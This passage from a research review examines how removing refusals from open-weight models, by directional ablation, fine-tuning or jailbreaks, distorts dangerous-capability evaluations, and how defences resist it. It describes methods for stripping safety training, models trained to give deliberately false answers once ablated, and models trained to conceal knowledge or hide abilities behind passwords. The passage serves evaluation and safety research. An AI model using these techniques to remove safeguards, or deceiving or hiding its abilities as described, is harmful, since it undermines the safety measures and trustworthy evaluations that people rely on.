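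A low average score can also come from damage to the model. When the ablated direction was measured at the end of the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.56 on the hard prompts, which looks like partial refusal. But 40% of its outputs never finished, and some reasoning chains looped endlessly or turned to gibberish. The team scored unfinished outputs as 0, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94. An evaluator who saw only the average would have tried to remove more refusals when the problem was damage from the edit.

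High scores need checking too. In one published sample, ablated GPT-OSS-20B treated a harmful request as fiction, and the judge gave the answer full marks. An answer like this may leave out knowledge the model has.

Searching for stock refusal phrases is particularly unreliable with reasoning models. Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled 50 responses by hand and found that a phrase search detected only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that two judge models agreed 84% of the time.

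Winninger's results for Qwen3-8B also differ sharply from those above. Ablating a single difference-of-means direction produced harmful answers to 7% of requests, compared with 80% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. Winninger used different prompts, a multilingual set for finding the direction, and judges that required an answer to contain harmful information, any of which could have affected the results.

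### The loss on reasoning tests

The team ran three tests on each model before and after ablation, none of which contains questions that a model should refuse. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, with 198 science questions. BBEH Mini is a 460-question sample from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

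The ablated model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. Its score typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a 20% loss would take a model from answering 50% of the questions correctly to answering 40%.

The researchers suggest that refusal is partly entangled with general ability, meaning that the refusal direction overlaps with features the model uses to reason. The first version of the study linked the direction to caution, and a model that loses some caution might plausibly check its working less often. That would make it worse at mathematics, where good reasoning often includes finding and correcting a mistake.

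Some evidence from a larger model supports the same conclusion, though it involves a different direction. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* separates a direction for the harmfulness of a request from the refusal direction in GPT-OSS-120B. Steering strongly along the harmfulness direction degraded the model's capability. If an evaluator's estimated refusal direction includes some of the harmfulness direction, ablating it could therefore reduce the model's ability for a reason unrelated to refusal. Refusal and ability are at least partly separable in this family, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply without any loss on GPQA.

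### Other explanations and how to test them

The benchmark comparison includes only two versions of each model, the original and the ablated one, so it can show a loss but not its cause. At least four other explanations could account for some of the loss.

Noise is most serious on AIME, which has only 30 problems. A model that normally solves 15 would solve 12 after a 20% loss, but two runs of the same unaltered model could plausibly differ by three problems. On GPQA Diamond, the same relative loss would be about 20 questions, roughly twice the standard error of the difference between two runs. Still, noise does not easily explain the overall pattern. If ablation had no effect, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall only about one time in fifty. The true chance is somewhat higher because each edited model contributes three scores, so the twelve are not independent. Repeating each test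 many times would show how much of a given loss is real. Repeating the edit also matters, because *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that residual refusal varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

Ablating a poorly estimated direction could damage a model in ways that ablating a better one would not. The team studying reasoning models chose the layer that gave the highest compliance while most outputs remained coherent. That standard is looser than the one used by Arditi and colleagues, who limited changes to harmless output.

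Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that much of the damage from ablation comes from other features mixed into the refusal direction. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard refusal direction had a cosine of −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. When Cristofano subtracted such overlaps before ablating, the KL divergence on ordinary text fell from 0.62 to 0.02, and refusals still disappeared. But by the formula for overlapping features, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.22 to a feature removes only about 5% of that feature's strength, so it is not obvious that these overlaps caused the higher divergence. Cristofano also measured how well the models predicted existing solutions to mathematics and coding problems, not whether they could solve them, and did not study long chains of thought. A direct test would ablate several directions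 that remove refusals equally well. If some of them left AIME and GPQA scores intact, the lower scores with the others would come from the choice of direction, not from removing refusals.

Small models may simply be fragile. Three of the four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study classes all three as distilled. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate deliberation without fully performing its function. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that models usually recovered from seven kinds of disruption to their chains of thought, and that larger models recovered better. An evaluator could test whether size matters by applying the same edit to models of several sizes from one family. Winninger's results show no simple trend with size. Qwen3-8B's MMLU scores held steady even after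 several directions were removed, but the 14B model's scores fell, and Winninger could not explain why.

**Accumulating damage** would make a slight impairment look much worse on a long task. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, any wrong step makes the answer wrong, and the original model gets each step right 99% of the time. It solves 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of such problems. If ablation lowers its accuracy per step to 98.5%, it solves 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 55%, a relative loss of 18%. On one-step questions it would lose only about half a percent, which would hardly change its MMLU score.

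The calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself, and von Recum and colleagues' findings suggest that it often would. But they disrupted a chain at one point and left the model's weights unchanged, whereas ablation affects every token, including those in which the model tries to correct a mistake. They also found that models recovered less well from early disruptions. To test for accumulation, an evaluator could group problems by the length of the original model's chain and see whether the loss grows with length. The evaluator could also have the original model answer from the ablated model's chain, swapping chains as Yang, Meier and colleagues did for refusals. If the original model also fails, the damage is in the chain.

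The most useful missing control is to ablate a random direction. If that lowers the scores just as much, the refusal direction has no special connection with reasoning. The two ablations must remove comparable amounts of activation, and giving both vectors a length of 1 does not ensure this. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1.6% of an activation's length. If the refusal direction accounted for 16%, ablating it would remove ten times as much. A fair control would use random directions along which activations on ordinary reasoning text are about as large as they are along the refusal direction.

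Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, show why it matters to ablate random directions as a control. They tested whether models could recognise that someone else had written the beginning of their previous answer, measured by how much more often a model said it intended a normal answer than a tampered one. In Qwen3-14B, ablating the refusal direction reduced this difference from 41.8 percentage points to 0.5. Ablating ten random directions, one at a time in the same weight matrices, reduced it to an average of −3.1, so the first result does not show that recognition depends on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction did have an effect of its own. Ablating it reduced the difference from 27.6 points to about zero, while ablating random directions reduced it only to 10.9.

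Nguyen and colleagues also ran MMLU on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. Neither kind of ablation changed a score by more than 2.1% of its original value. The larger losses on AIME, GPQA and BBEH Mini could therefore depend on long reasoning, but they could also come from harder questions or a different choice of direction. Running the same random control on those three tests, with and without thinking, would help narrow down the cause.

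### What a 20% loss does near a threshold

An evaluator has to account for the loss of ability, whatever its cause. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The original model would score 70% if it answered every question. Ablation removes all refusals but also reduces the number of questions the model can answer correctly by 20%. The ablated version therefore scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, and the model appears to fall below the threshold.

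The evaluator sees only the 56% and has to work backwards:

original score = measured score ÷ (1 − relative loss)

A 5% loss would put the original at 59%, just under the threshold, and a 30% loss would put it at 80%. The typical range of losses in the four models is therefore too wide to settle the decision. If the loss could be as high as 30%, the ablated model would have to score below 42% to rule out an original score of 60%. It would have to score lower still to allow for sampling error, which is about 3.5 points either way on 200 questions.

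Measuring how much ablation lowers the model's performance on harmless questions would narrow the range, but only if those questions require similar reasoning. An evaluator who used MMLU might find a 2% loss and correct the 56% to 57%, still below the threshold, even though the model had lost 20% of its performance on the long problems that the test was meant to assess.

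## Many edits of the same models: how much results vary

The study of reasoning models tested the abilities of only one edited version of each model, and a different edit might have done more or less damage to them. Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran two comparisons of different edits to the same models. The edited versions differed widely in the abilities they kept and in how often they still refused.

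### A 19-point loss from one implementation

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four public implementations of directional ablation on models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four delete a refusal direction, but they differ in how they choose it and in where and how strongly they apply the edit. One searches automatically through many possible edits, and others calculate a single edit directly. Young tested three models on GSM8K, both unedited and after editing with three of the implementations. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

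| Model | Original | Automatic search | Single edit, first implementation | Single edit, second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

One edit of Yi lowered its score by 18.8 points, while another raised it by 1.5. The loss is about ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance does not explain it. The gain is smaller than one standard error and is probably noise. Of the other seven changes, only DeepSeek's 4.5-point loss exceeded one point.

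Young suggests that refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning inside the model. But the other two edits of Yi also deleted a refusal direction and did not harm its arithmetic, so any overlap depends on which direction is deleted and how. Those two edits may also have removed fewer refusals. The study counted remaining refusals only for the automatic search, so its results can't rule this out. Since an edit that changed nothing would preserve every ability, a fair comparison of capability loss needs edited versions that still refuse at similar rates.

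### Answer format and quantization

Some of Yi's loss may come from how it formatted its answers rather than from worse arithmetic. The 2025 study scored GSM8K by strict matching, which gives credit only if the model states its final number in a prescribed form. An edited model that gives the right number in an ordinary sentence gets no credit. The drop amounts to about 250 of the full test's 1,319 answers, and nobody has reported how many of those contained the right number.

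Answer format probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The same edited Yi also lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on HellaSwag, each nearly three times its standard error. These benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of given options, so the score doesn't depend on how the model writes its answer. The edit therefore did some damage that strict matching can't explain. But these losses are much smaller than the 19-point loss, so format could still explain a good part of it, as could small errors that accumulate over several steps of working.

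Young's much larger study of November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used a more lenient rule for finding the number in an answer, and none of its edited models lost more than 8 points on GSM8K. Because the models and edits also differed, this is only weak evidence that strict matching had inflated the earlier loss. On a programming test in the same study, the software that extracted the model's code dropped the first word of every program, so every program failed. Young repaired the software and rescored the saved answers. An evaluator could do the same for a suspicious GSM8K result with almost no extra work.

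Quantization is the other possible explanation. The 2025 study tested each model with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory. Rounding affects both the original and the edited version, so most of its effect should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. It would matter only if the edited weights were more sensitive to rounding, which is possible because an edit can change the range of values that the rounding has to cover. But the other two edits of Yi were rounded the same way and showed no clear loss, so rounding would have to interact with one particular edit to explain the result. Young tested neither explanation, though repeating the test at full precision would settle whether rounding was responsible.

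### Forty-two edits under one set of rules

Young's 2026 study covers five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The models have 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young edited each one with four or five methods, using the same prompts and the same nominal search budget. From each search, Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those whose first-token KL divergence from the original was at most 0.1. This produced 42 edited models.

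Young tested each on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, an instruction-following test, and two tests of writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). Each edited model's average score was between 4.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the original's. This is reassuring, but a small average change can include a large loss on one benchmark, as with an edited OLMo 2 32B that lost 13.2 points on MBPP. Young also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the results do not conflict with the larger losses found in models that reason at length.

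Residual refusal varied far more. On 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, the 42 models still refused from under 1% to 90% of the time. The model that refused 90%, a version of Gemma 4 31B, refused about as often as the original. An evaluator who relied on its file name, which labels it as having refusals removed, and ran a capability test on it would mostly be scoring refusals.

Part of the variation comes from model design. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation step rescales each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream, multiplying each number in the vector by a separate factor. This can reintroduce the refusal direction after a weight edit has removed it. In the earlier example, the refusal direction was r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the edited layer added (0.4, −0.3, −1), which has no component along r. If the normalisation doubles the first number and leaves the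 others alone, the addition becomes (0.8, −0.3, −1). Its dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so the layer again adds a component along r. In these models, editing the weights is therefore not equivalent to ablating the activations.

Young made four further edits that corrected for this step, one for each of the Gemma and OLMo models in the main study. Two did serious damage, lowering OLMo 2 32B's average score by 8.1 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 21.4. Gemma lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on following instructions and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. These losses and the average imply that its GSM8K score changed by less than a point, so an evaluator who checked only arithmetic would have missed that the model could no longer program reliably.

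### Making the same edit twice

Many editing tools use random numbers to search for a good edit, so running one again with a different seed can produce a different model. On the smallest pair, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B, Young ran each method a second time with a new seed. Residual refusal changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. (Three of the repeats also used a smaller batch size because the computer ran out of memory, so the seed may not be responsible for all of the difference.)

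As with repeated fine-tuning runs, the difference in residual refusal affects test scores. A model that is right on 60% of the questions it answers would score 54% if it refused 10% of all questions and 39% if it refused 35%.

The choice of seed can also produce a spurious finding. With the first seed, one method left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer Qwen model than in the older one, but with the second seed the difference was zero. The first result alone would have looked like evidence that newer safety training is more robust. Each of the larger models had only one run per method, so their individual results may also depend on the seed, though it is not known whether larger models vary as much as these two small ones.

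Rebuilding an edit from saved settings may not reproduce the same model. One of the methods fits its edit to the model's activations, so rebuilding the edit means fitting it again. When Young did this on a different graphics processor from the one used in the search, the number of refusals on 100 test prompts changed by 5 to 9, compared with at most 2 on the original machine. For an audit, keeping the edited weights themselves is safest.

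The measured refusal rate also depends on what the prompts are about. Young drew 772 of the 972 prompts from public test sets and 200 from a separate collection of requests for malicious code. Averaged over the methods that delete directions, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate after ablation was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests but 7 points lower on the public prompts. An evaluator testing cyber capabilities therefore needs a refusal rate measured on cyber requests, because a general figure could be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

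### Divergence at the first token and over whole answers

Each search limited first-token KL divergence because it takes little compute to measure, in the hope that an edit which barely changes the first token's probabilities has barely changed the model.

Across 56 edited models, first-token KL divergence had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the change in average capability, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the Gemma model that lost 53 points on HumanEval had met the divergence limit of 0.1. The 2025 study contains a small example of the same mismatch. Its automatic search gave DeepSeek a divergence of 0.043, the lowest of eight models, and Mistral 0.317, but DeepSeek lost 4.5 points on GSM8K and Mistral lost 0.2.

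The correlation of −0.03 may be weak partly because all 56 models had already met the divergence limit. Their divergences therefore covered a narrow range, which tends to weaken a correlation. A divergence of 1.6, which two models reached in the 2025 study, might still be a useful warning. The result does show that a low divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is undamaged.

Young also measured divergence over whole answers. The original model first answered 350 harmless prompts. The study then calculated how much less probable the edited model found those same answers, averaged over their tokens:

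divergence = average over tokens of [log p(token, original) − log p(token, edited)]

In each case the model's input is the prompt and the original model's answer up to that token. Small differences add up. With a divergence of 0.05 per token, the total over a 200-token answer is 10, so the edited model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely to write exactly that answer, even though the first token may be as probable as before.

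This measure had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability, so models that had moved further from the original tended to lose more. The correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in rank order, partly because the measure does not distinguish damage from rewording. A model that now phrases its answers differently, or gives shorter explanations, diverges from the original without being any worse. The prompts were also all harmless, so the measure would miss a change confined to hazardous subjects. An evaluator can use whole-answer divergence to spot suspect edits, but has to run capability tests to find out what was lost.

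### Why keyword counts and judge models disagree

The tool in the 2026 study counts an answer as a refusal if its first 100 tokens contain any of 33 stock phrases. Young compared this count with the labels of WildGuard, a judge model that reads both the request and the answer. The two methods' averages over the 42 edited models differed by only half a point, but their results for an individual model typically differed by 7 points, with either method giving the higher count.

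A keyword search can undercount or overcount refusals. It misses a refusal when an edited model declines in words that are not on the list or changes the subject. It also wrongly counts a refusal when the model answers in full and then adds that the act is illegal. Overcounting increases with the length of text searched. When Young searched whole responses of up to 512 tokens for the same phrases, the keyword count was 8.4 points higher than the judge's.

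The whole-response keyword search and the judge disagreed on about 8% of the original models' responses and about 28% of the edited models' responses. Stock phrases identify ordinary refusals reasonably well because safety training makes those refusals so uniform, but editing makes them less uniform.

The 2025 study had found a more extreme case. In 900 responses from six edited models, a keyword list put the share of harmful requests answered at 72%, while a trained classifier put it at 96%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two figures were 50% and 100%. When Young dropped general words such as "illegal" from the list, the overall keyword figure rose to 97%. The two methods then nearly agreed on the rate but still disagreed about most of the refusals. The shorter list flagged 29 responses as refusals and the classifier flagged 39, but only 11 responses were flagged by both.

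Judge models can also be wrong. WildGuard and a second judge agreed closely on the edited models' responses, but judges can share the same errors, and nobody checked the labels by hand. Young recommends that people read a sample of the disputed responses and a smaller sample of those on which the methods agree. This would take an evaluator a modest amount of work and would probably improve the estimate more than adding another automatic judge.

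### When a refusal passes for inability

A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless, because the model might describe the subject in general terms, leave out the step that matters, or answer an easier and safer question. In the 2026 study's main comparison, WildGuard judged only 56% of the responses it did not label as refusals to be harmful, and another classifier judged only 75% of them harmful. Some of the other responses were presumably harmless answers to borderline requests. Others may have been cut short, since about two thirds of the edited models' non-refusals reached the 512-token limit. The harmfulness percentages don't measure whether an answer was correct.

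The study's review of earlier work cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The model may have lacked the skill for most of the remaining tasks, or it may have attempted some of them without real effort. An evaluator cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

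Such responses distort capability test scores. Suppose the original model could answer 60% of the questions correctly. The edited version keeps that ability but refuses 5% of the questions outright and evades another 15%, so it scores 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. An evaluator who counts only the outright refusals divides 48% by 0.95 and concludes that the model is right 51% of the time when it answers. The 9-point drop from 60% looks like ignorance or damage from the edit, but it comes from the evasive replies.

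Overcounting refusals causes the reverse error. A model with the same 60% accuracy that answers 96% of the questions scores 58%. If a keyword search counts its frequent disclaimers as refusals and reports a compliance rate of only 72%, dividing the score by that rate gives 80%, which greatly overestimates the model's accuracy.

### Training that helps refusals survive

So far the distortions have been accidental. Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, since anyone can edit a model with open weights. If these defences come into use, evaluators who make their own compliant variants will have to deal with them.

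In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ablation works so well because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which concentrates the signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, state that the model will not help, and offer an ethical reason. The training data also included ordinary requests and answers to keep the models useful.

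After ablation, the models with this training still refused 91% to 97% of harmful questions, compared with 14% to 21% for the models without it. Ablation also harmed general capability more in two of the three models with the training. The table gives MMLU scores before and after ablation.

| Model | Ordinary refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
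| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the models' general functioning. The evidence comes only from small models, and the pattern does not hold for the 3-billion-parameter one, but it is what one would expect if the deleted direction now represented more than refusal.

An evaluator could misread such a model in two ways. The first is to take the drop in its MMLU score as a limit on its knowledge, although the released version still has that knowledge and would score higher on the same test. The second is to mistake a refusal for a weak answer. Each refusal opens with an accurate overview of the topic, so a keyword search of only the opening may miss the refusal that follows. A grader looking for a working answer may then see a vague, introductory one and conclude that the model knows only the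 basics.

Other defences make the refusal direction harder to find. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a decoy signal that appears on harmful prompts but does not control refusal. The difference between the average activations then points mostly along the decoy. If the decoy is at right angles to the true direction and three times as strong, the estimated direction has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the true one. By the formula for overlapping features, deleting the estimated direction removes only 10% of the refusal signal.

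Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the model that read it. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point but raised refusals after ablation by only about 2 points. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals rose by 15 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness.

A newer model may keep more of its refusals after ablation because its training data were more diverse, even if its developer did not intend to make it resistant. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied openings for refusals made ablation less effective. With eight different openings, ablation lowered the refusal rate by as much as 55 percentage points at one stage of training. With sixteen, the largest reduction was about 38 points.

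An evaluator who looks for plain refusals that remain after an edit can at least see them, but an automatic test would score them as wrong answers.

### Training that makes an altered model answer falsely

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a more deceptive defence, which does not try to keep the refusals in place. The models are trained to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone ablates the refusal direction. The aim is to keep attackers from trusting the answers, since they cannot tell which ones will fail.

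The training simulates the edit. At each step, it calculates what the model would do with the refusal direction removed and rewards a false answer in that state. Two other terms hold the released model in place:

loss = −log p(false answer, ablated) − log p(refusal, released) + λ × KL divergence on harmless requests

The first term trains the model to give the false answers, the second keeps the original refusals, and the third, weighted by λ, keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original model's. A later stage samples answers from the model in its ablated state and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

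To test whether simulating ablation during training makes the difference, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase, both with and without the simulation. With it, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before the model was actually ablated and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78% of responses before ablation and 0.14% afterwards. This is strong evidence that training can make a behaviour depend on whether the model has been ablated, at least when the behaviour is producing a simple phrase.

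The defence's effect on hazardous requests was less complete but still large. It met its targets in seven of eight models. After those seven were ablated, a GPT-4.1 judge found an error that would make the procedure fail in 51% to 90% of their answers to unfamiliar chemical and biological requests. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in ablated models without the defence.

Most of the usual checks would miss this. WMDP scores did not fall by more than noise, because the training leaves the knowledge in place and changes only what the edited model writes. GSM8K scores also held up. A compliance classifier rated the ablated models almost 100% successful. On 50 StrongREJECT requests, the ablated Qwen3-14B averaged 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, but 91% of its answers contained a fatal error with the defence, compared with 32% without it. A grader with a detailed marking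 scheme can also miss false answers if the scheme checks only whether the right topics are present. Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost marks under one such scheme.

Suppose an outside evaluator ablates a model with this training, finds no refusals and a high WMDP score, and asks experts to grade its answers. The experts find most of them wrong because the edit triggered errors, though the original model could do better. The evaluator would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model knows isolated facts but can't combine them into a working procedure, and so is not yet dangerous.

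Testing the altered model on harmless laboratory questions would not reliably expose the problem. On a test of protocol details, such as the correct value for a step, the defended models lost only about 3 points on average after ablation, although gpt-oss-20b lost nearly 10. A high error rate does not prove that a defence is present either, because 45% of the ablated gpt-oss-20b's answers to the hazardous requests contained a fatal error even without the defence. The model may have lacked the knowledge, or the ablation may have damaged it.

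The developer still has the weights from before the defensive training and can make a compliant variant from them, but an outside evaluator has to ask whether the released model received such training. Russinovich considers disclosure a requirement for using the defence, mainly to protect innocent people who download an edited copy and believe its answers.

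## Measuring lost ability against known answers

A model altered to stop refusing can attempt every request and still get most of the answers wrong. To measure how much ability the alteration removed, researchers need to know the correct answers and how well the original model would have done if it had not refused. They rarely know either for hazardous questions, so some train a model to refuse questions it used to answer on a harmless subject, and others compare altered models on ordinary tasks with checkable answers.

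### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, started with models whose accuracy they had measured on 1,000 GSM8K problems and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP. They made the models refuse one of these subjects, either with an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning them on refusals. After the fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B refused about 95% of the GSM8K problems. The team then used eight methods of overcoming refusals, known as jailbreaks, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that a method costs:

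tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when complying) ÷ original accuracy

Refused questions do not count towards the tax, so it measures competence separately from compliance.

Most of the eight methods work by changing the prompt, and their taxes ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the GSM8K problems, and the method with the highest tax reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Methods that overcame refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so a high compliance rate was weak evidence that the answers were right. The tax was about as high in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the smaller ones, but this has not held for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that under prompt-based methods Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus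 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Losses were larger on reasoning than on recall.

The artificial refusals did not cause these losses. When the researchers revoked the system prompt's instruction to refuse, the model regained its full accuracy. Training a model to refuse questions on one subject also left its performance on other subjects intact. A Llama 3.1 8B trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on MMLU's humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before the training.

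Nikolić and colleagues tried fine-tuning, one of the eight methods, on the 8B and 70B models and report that it largely preserved accuracy in both subjects. Zhu and colleagues describe its tax as near zero. This is the most direct evidence so far that compliance fine-tuning can recover nearly all of an ability that a model had refused to show.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the training data paired questions with proper answers in the subject that the model had learned to refuse. An evaluator working on biological weapons would need experts to write such answers, and the answers themselves would be dangerous. In FAR.AI's study, the poor written answers came from models trained on short, chatty examples. Good training answers may also teach the model some of the subject, which would hide any damage. Directional ablation was not among the eight methods tested, so there is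 no equivalent figure for it.

The tax can also be misleading when a method overcomes only some of the refusals, as several did. Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the altered one answers only 500 and gets 400 right. Both are 80% accurate, so the tax is zero. But if those 500 were easier than average and the original got 450 of them right, accuracy on them fell from 90% to 80%, a relative loss of 11%. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the two models on the same 500 questions, but only with artificial refusals, because with real ones there are no answers from the original model to compare.

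### Do artificial refusals behave like real ones?

Developers use fine-tuning on refusals as one method of safety training, which is a reason to expect the results to carry over. But there are also reasons to expect real refusals to be harder to remove cleanly.

Two arguments suggest that tests using artificial refusals understate the loss of ability, though neither has been tested directly. First, a model trained to refuse mathematics had already practised answering mathematics questions during its original post-training, so removing the refusal restores an old habit. A safety-trained model may never have practised giving full answers to hazardous questions, so it could comply and still present its knowledge badly. Second, real refusals may be more closely tied to the subject matter. If the refusal direction partly represents danger, as Arditi and colleagues thought possible, a test based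 on refused arithmetic would probably miss the damage from deleting it.

Nikolić and colleagues came closer to real safety training by testing Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used GPT-4o to rewrite GSM8K math problems to be about crimes while keeping the arithmetic the same, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. They also made a version about odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems Claude could solve in that version, so that confusing wording would not count as lost ability. Prompt-based methods of bypassing refusals reduced accuracy by up to 26%. For example, in the harmless version of a problem about two workers' pay, Claude correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms of goods. When the goods were illegal drugs, it misapplied the pay rises and answered 7.

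Competence can therefore also fall when a method overcomes real safety training. The fall was much smaller than 92%, but the two figures come from different models, so they do not show whether overcoming real or artificial refusals reduces competence more. The team did not fine-tune Claude, and the problems needed only arithmetic, so this experiment did not test the effects of fine-tuning or the effects on hazardous knowledge.

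The same question arises in research on other kinds of hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. According to the paper, failures to elicit abilities from these models differ from failures that arise naturally.

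*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to conceal facts they know about sensitive topics, so researchers did not have to add the concealment artificially. Fine-tuning the models to be honest was among the most effective ways to get the correct facts. This is better evidence that fine-tuning works on concealment added by a developer. But recalling a fact is easier than working through a procedure, and a model that hides facts by giving false answers may work differently from one that refuses.

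A direct test would compare compliant variants with a version of the same model that never learned to refuse, using harmful tasks that can be graded reliably. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to models that never learned to refuse, and suggest cybersecurity as a subject that can be graded reliably.

### Security tasks that models sometimes refuse

Models also refuse many legitimate cybersecurity tasks because the tasks resemble attacks. In the experiment that Young's review cites, David and Gervais (2026, *Ablating Safety*) tested three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 30 tasks of this kind, all authorised defensive work such as repairing vulnerable code. Each task has a list of concepts that a good answer should mention, and the score is the share that appear in the answer.

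Another ten requests asked for help with unauthorised activity. Answers to these counted as unsafe compliance if they described a procedure without refusing, whether or not the procedure would work. The table gives averages over the three models. The general score comes from 20 harmless tasks in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects.

| Method | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe compliance |
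|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt saying the work is authorised | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Ablation: refusal direction | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Ablation: four refusal directions | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Ablation: refusal direction from topic-matched prompts | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Ablation: random direction | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
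| Ablation: "harmless" direction | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LoRA: general examples only | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| LoRA: security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| LoRA: refusal suppression | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| LoRA: refusal suppression and general examples | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Ablating the refusal direction made unsafe compliance nearly five times as common but raised the security score by only 0.04. David and Gervais conclude that compliance is not evidence of competence. The principle is right, but these two numbers are weak support for it because they come from different requests. The original models refused most of the unauthorised requests but only 17% of the security tasks, so removing refusals could raise compliance much more than the security score.

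The original models had an average score of 0.46 and complied with 83% of tasks. If refused tasks earned nothing, the models averaged 0.46 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Removing every refusal would then raise the overall score only to about 0.55, assuming the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. Ablation reduced refusals to 11%, which predicts a score of 0.55 × 0.89 ≈ 0.49. The actual score was 0.50, which is consistent with ablation having done no damage.

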